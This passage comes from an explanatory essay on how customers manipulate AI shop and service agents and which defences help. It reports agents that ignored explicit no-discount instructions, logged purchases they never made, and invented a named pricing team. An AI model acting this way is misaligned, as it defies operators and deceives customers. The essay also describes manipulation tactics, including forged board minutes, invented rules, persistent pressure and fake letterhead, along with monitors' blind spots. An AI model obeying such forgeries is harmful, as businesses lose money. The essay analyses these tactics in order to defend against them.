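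Anthropic counts the compulsory price checks among its most effective changes, and found that better instructions also reduced unwise discounts. But customers had begun to tire of asking for deals, so some of the improvement may reflect fewer attempts. The models, tools and instructions changed over the same months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. The founders said in the interview that Claudius, on a newer model, had become better at avoiding prices that were too low.

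Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. During a vote to choose the manager's name, one employee convinced it that everyone at Apple supported his suggestion, and it added 164,000 votes. The vote ended with Claudius announcing that a human employee had become chief executive, and the project's overseers had to step in.

### Trials outside Anthropic

In late 2025, journalists at The Wall Street Journal spent three weeks with both versions of the shop, according to an account by the Journal's Joanna Stern carried by the Greek news outlet To Vima. The first version kept to its rules until nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One reporter then sent more than 140 messages to get it to declare a one-day free-for-all. After a colleague cited an invented company rule, the shop stopped charging altogether.

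The second version refused to cut prices until the first reporter presented a forged company document and forged minutes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's powers. Claudius passed these on, the manager accepted them, and everything was free again. The new safeguards made the trick harder, since it now took forgery as well as persistence. But according to Stern, the minutes were obviously AI-generated, so the extra effort was probably small.

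Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the long history of messages made it harder for Claudius to keep track of its instructions. If so, an agent that starts a new conversation with each customer should be harder to wear down. Separate conversations would also prevent one customer from changing the price for everyone else.

A newer agent did better against a forgery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes how about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tried to break an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for a conference. One sent a letter on fake hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff and telling the agent to treat a request as official. The agent rejected it. But Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson responded as though the test had been about illegal goods, and even the first Claudius had refused orders for sensitive items,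 so the result is weak evidence that the agent would have protected the company's money.

The same agent lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. Errors like these undermine any safeguard that relies on the agent's own records.

Andon Labs also runs a San Francisco shop that is open to the public, where an AI called Luna manages human clerks. According to blooloop, the company said preventing theft was one of the jobs that required people. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a report that the shop's initial $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 by September. We can't infer much about abuse from this loss, because the shop had few visitors and its sales didn't cover the cost of running the AI.

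In most of these trials, people were trying to break the agent for fun. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines at AI companies and similar firms, and reports that people usually tried to fool each agent several times a day. Even two attempts a day at each machine would make 14 a day from just over 500 users. These testers could share tricks with colleagues and faced no penalty. A customer seeking a €45 refund for a vase has less time to spare and could lose their account, so the trials probably exaggerate how often paying customers would cheat.

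They may also underestimate how much a determined cheat would take. A reporter who talks an agent into buying a PlayStation publicizes the fault, so the company can fix it, whereas a customer who finds a reliable way to get €45 refunds has good reason to keep quiet and use it again.

### Defences tested in simulation

Hashemi Rad and colleagues tried two defences on the AI agents in the mock online shop. The defences reduced the failure rate by an average of 8.35% to 9.41%, apparently in percentage points. If that applies to the main test, failures would fall from 39% of attacks to about 30%, which is still far too high for an agent that can send money.

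An agent can block every cheat by refusing everyone, so Hashemi Rad and colleagues also measured how well it served honest customers. They multiplied the share of attacks an agent refused by the share of matching honest requests it completed. An agent that refuses 90% of attacks but completes only half of the honest requests would score 0.45, while one that refuses 70% and completes 90% would score 0.63. Neither defence consistently improved this score.

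Results like these depend on how the simulated customer behaves. Language models tend to play customers who are too cooperative, which *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls "benevolence bias". In the airline tests by Nakash and colleagues, a customer who had planned around the policy succeeded in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for appeals to the agent's emotions and 35% for a well-known script for getting a model to ignore its rules. A company that tested its agent only with such scripts would think it much safer than it is. Nakash and colleagues also tried several simple defences, which gave some protection but not enough.

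### Checking claims against records

A cashier could see what the customer was buying, and an AI agent can similarly check a claim against the order, the delivery record and any earlier refunds. The check is most reliable when the payment software enforces it. The software then blocks a refund unless the order exists and belongs to the customer, even if the customer has persuaded the agent to approve it. This stops false claims about insurance, ownership or a manager's approval from working. The simulations support such checks, since GPT-4o broke the airline's other rules much more often than a rule it could check with a tool.

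The check fails if customers can supply the record themselves, as the reporter did with the forged minutes. An approval should count only if it arrives through a system that customers can't write to.

Customers can adapt to record checks by making claims that no record covers, such as saying that the soup was cold. Honest customers lose out when the records are wrong. Suppose 100 customers ask for refunds because couriers wrongly marked their parcels as delivered, and another 50 falsely say theirs never came. An agent that always trusts the record will refuse all 150, including the 100 who are honest. A claim that contradicts the record is therefore a better reason to ask for more information than to refuse.

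### Limits on what the agent may grant

Companies can write limits into an agent's instructions. Zhang, for example, told a test shop's agent not to create discounts. But agents don't always follow such instructions. Andon Labs' agents gave discounts even after the company had explicitly told them not to.

In one case, an agent offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked to buy 1,000 of these credits, and the agent agreed to provide $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Payment software that never issues more credit than a customer has paid for would have prevented this without anyone judging whether the customer was honest.

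A limit of this kind protected the small British business whose chatbot offered 80% off, because the website rejected the discount code. But an agent with a payment limit can still promise more than it can pay. Hinojosa notes that when a chatbot contradicts the rest of a company's website, the customer can't tell which is right. The company should therefore also restrict what the agent may offer, for example by letting it quote only discounts that the software has already approved.

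Customers can get around a cap on individual refunds by making many small claims. With a limit of €50 per refund, someone with a lie that always works can take €2,600 a year by claiming every week. If refunds above a total of €100 a year need a person's approval, the agent can't lose more than €100 a year to that account. The total should include discounts and credits as well as refunds, because Project Vend's savings on discounts came with a rise in refunds. Honest customers with large claims, such as someone whose €400 television arrives broken, would have to wait for an employee.

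### Named accounts and limits on retries

An agent can record each refusal on the customer's account, so it can detect repeat attempts without recognising the customer's face. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance of success, a limit of three attempts keeps the customer's overall chance to about 9%. The limit has to apply to the claim, so that the customer can't reset it by opening a new chat.

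Customers can get around a limit on attempts by opening more accounts, much as scan-and-go customers could get a new loyalty card. Five accounts with three attempts each would raise the chance of at least one success to 37%. Linking accounts that share a payment card or delivery address would make this harder, but it could penalise people who live with a cheat.

Honest customers sometimes have to repeat themselves because the agent misunderstood. When a reporter tried to buy an Olipop, a brand of soda, Luna replied that the shop didn't sell lollipops. A retry limit should therefore count only claims that the agent understood and refused, and a customer who reaches the limit should be transferred to a person instead of being permanently blocked.

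The account should record what happened, such as three refunds in a month, and not general lessons the agent has drawn from past cases. *MemEvoBench* gives examples of how such lessons go wrong. An agent that remembers giving full refunds for lost parcels might extend them to customers who signed for their goods. Another might remember that cheap gifts have no warranty and refuse every repair request for a gift, even where the law requires a repair.

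### Reviewing a sample of transcripts

A cashier could notice something odd while it was happening. Reviewers who read transcripts usually notice it later, so they are better at stopping a trick from spreading than at preventing its first use. A company that reads a random 2% of conversations will probably miss a trick that is used once, but if customers use it in 50 conversations, the company has a 64% chance of reading at least one of them.

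Reviewers also have to recognise the trick. A false claim about a broken vase reads like a true one, so review works best against rule violations, invented approvals and changing stories. Reviewers need the customer's records as well as the transcript to notice many of these.

In 2025 Andon Labs' staff read almost every customer conversation, and AI monitors looked for clear cases of misbehaviour by the agents. To save money, the company showed each monitor only a short stretch of messages, so the monitors often couldn't tell whether a statement was true. A second model therefore reviewed longer stretches afterwards. By the time the founders appeared on the Latent Space podcast, they were skimming the logs and having models read them occasionally, and they admitted that they were probably missing things.

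Customers may learn to avoid phrases that get conversations flagged, or spread a trick over several conversations. A company that reads only flagged conversations won't know what it is missing, just as shops' partial audits found far fewer errors than full ones. Reading a random sample as well helps with this and takes modest staff time. At five minutes each, reading 2% of 10,000 monthly conversations takes about 17 hours. Most flagged customers may be honest, as with self-checkout alarms. Customers also lose some privacy when staff read their conversations, which matters more at a pharmacy than at a shop selling vases.

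### Prompts to correct a claim

An agent could adapt the self-checkout prompt by asking customers, before it submits a claim, whether they would like to check the delivery date or the number of damaged items. This could catch honest mistakes and make it easy for a customer having second thoughts about a false claim to correct it.

The evidence for using prompts with AI service agents is inferred from shops, where a prompt appears because a camera has seen an unscanned item. An agent has equally good grounds for a prompt only when a customer's claim conflicts with a record. It couldn't prompt a customer in the same way for falsely claiming that a vase arrived broken if no record contradicted the claim.

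A dishonest customer can also use the prompts to find out what the company knows. If the agent reveals that the courier photographed the parcel on the doorstep, the customer can switch from "it never came" to "it came broken". The agent should ask for the customer's full account and save it before mentioning the record. This takes an honest customer a few extra seconds, but they may feel accused if the agent asks about every claim.

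### Referral to a person

AI agents can refer decisions to a human, much as a cashier calls for help, and two cases from Andon Labs show how this can prevent mistakes. A customer pretending to have $1 million persuaded one agent to write an email to MIT about licensing algorithms, but a human reviewer blocked it. Another agent put everything on sale for $1, including a Tesla Cybertruck. After questions about whether the shop could afford this, the agent asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the orders.

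Both agents had already accepted the customer's claims or approved a bad deal, so the company can't rely on the agent to detect when it needs help. Fixed triggers, such as a large payment or a claim of special permission, are safer. Customers may adapt by keeping each claim just below the trigger, or by asking for a person if they expect staff to be more sympathetic.

The main drawback for honest customers is having to wait for staff. Andon Labs handled refunds manually, and customers had to wait when its staff were slow to respond. A company also needs enough staff to review the cases its agent refers. If an agent receives 1,000 requests a day and refers 5% of them, reviewing them at six minutes each takes five hours. At 15%, it takes 15 hours, and an overloaded reviewer may start approving everything, much as an attendant with too many machines stops watching them. Hashemi Rad and colleagues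 argue that an agent is not trustworthy in practice if it hands customers to a person when it could have helped them itself.

### Whether the agent should seem more human

People behave better when they care what someone thinks of them, so a more humanlike agent might make customers more honest. Kim and colleagues found less unethical behaviour towards machines with humanlike features. Customers who feel that someone has listened to them may also feel less entitled to retaliate.

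In Zurich, a recorded human voice did not make people more honest. According to Stern, the journalists treated Claudius almost as a colleague, but they still worked together to outsmart it, though they were playing a game. A friendly agent may also be easier to exploit. Anthropic suspects that training models to be helpful led them to run the shop like a friend who wants to be nice.

An AI service agent can be warm without pretending to be human. In *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after a purchase, although the policy allows only 14, and threatens to leave bad reviews. One model kept repeating the policy, and the customer ended up more upset. A version trained to manage emotions acknowledged the customer's feelings, asked what was really wrong and offered a solution within the policy, which the customer accepted. This is a single simulated conversation,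 but it suggests that an agent can be considerate without giving in.

The case for making customers think they are dealing with a person is weaker. Doing so misleads honest customers, and any restraint it creates may disappear once customers find out. Agents can also take the pretence further than the company intended. When someone asked one of Andon Labs' agents who made sure its prices were fair, it described a pricing team that didn't exist and named four members.

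### Whether to tell customers that a person may review the conversation

A notice that staff may read the conversation could restore some of the worry about looking dishonest that customers lose when a machine replaces an employee. It may also make them think they are more likely to be caught. Customers have a reasonable interest in knowing who might read about their illness or debts, whether or not the notice reduces cheating.

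The coin-toss experiment supports this only indirectly. Participants cheated less when they reported to a person who heard them immediately, whereas a reviewer might read the transcript a week later or never. Customers may learn to ignore the notice if they never see any consequences, as Austrian newspaper readers seem to have done with the legal warning. Some dishonest customers may even welcome the notice. *Human vs. algorithmic auditors* points out that people might expect a human checker to miss more lies than a machine, or to be more sympathetic.

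The notice could also discourage honest people from making embarrassing complaints. A customer with a faulty medical product may be as embarrassed by a human reviewer as some shoppers are by a cashier when buying a pregnancy test. However, the paper cites research in which people disliked surveillance by algorithms more than by humans, so customers wouldn't necessarily be more comfortable with a notice that mentions only automated monitoring.

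Explaining the checks in a notice to customers may matter more than mentioning a person. In the Paderborn experiment, students exaggerated more to an algorithm than to a person only when the rules of the checks were hidden, though the groups were small. A company could tell customers that it compares refund claims with delivery records and that staff read a sample of conversations, without revealing which claims trigger a review. This is fairer than reading transcripts in secret and probably deters more cheating than a vague warning, provided the reviews happen.
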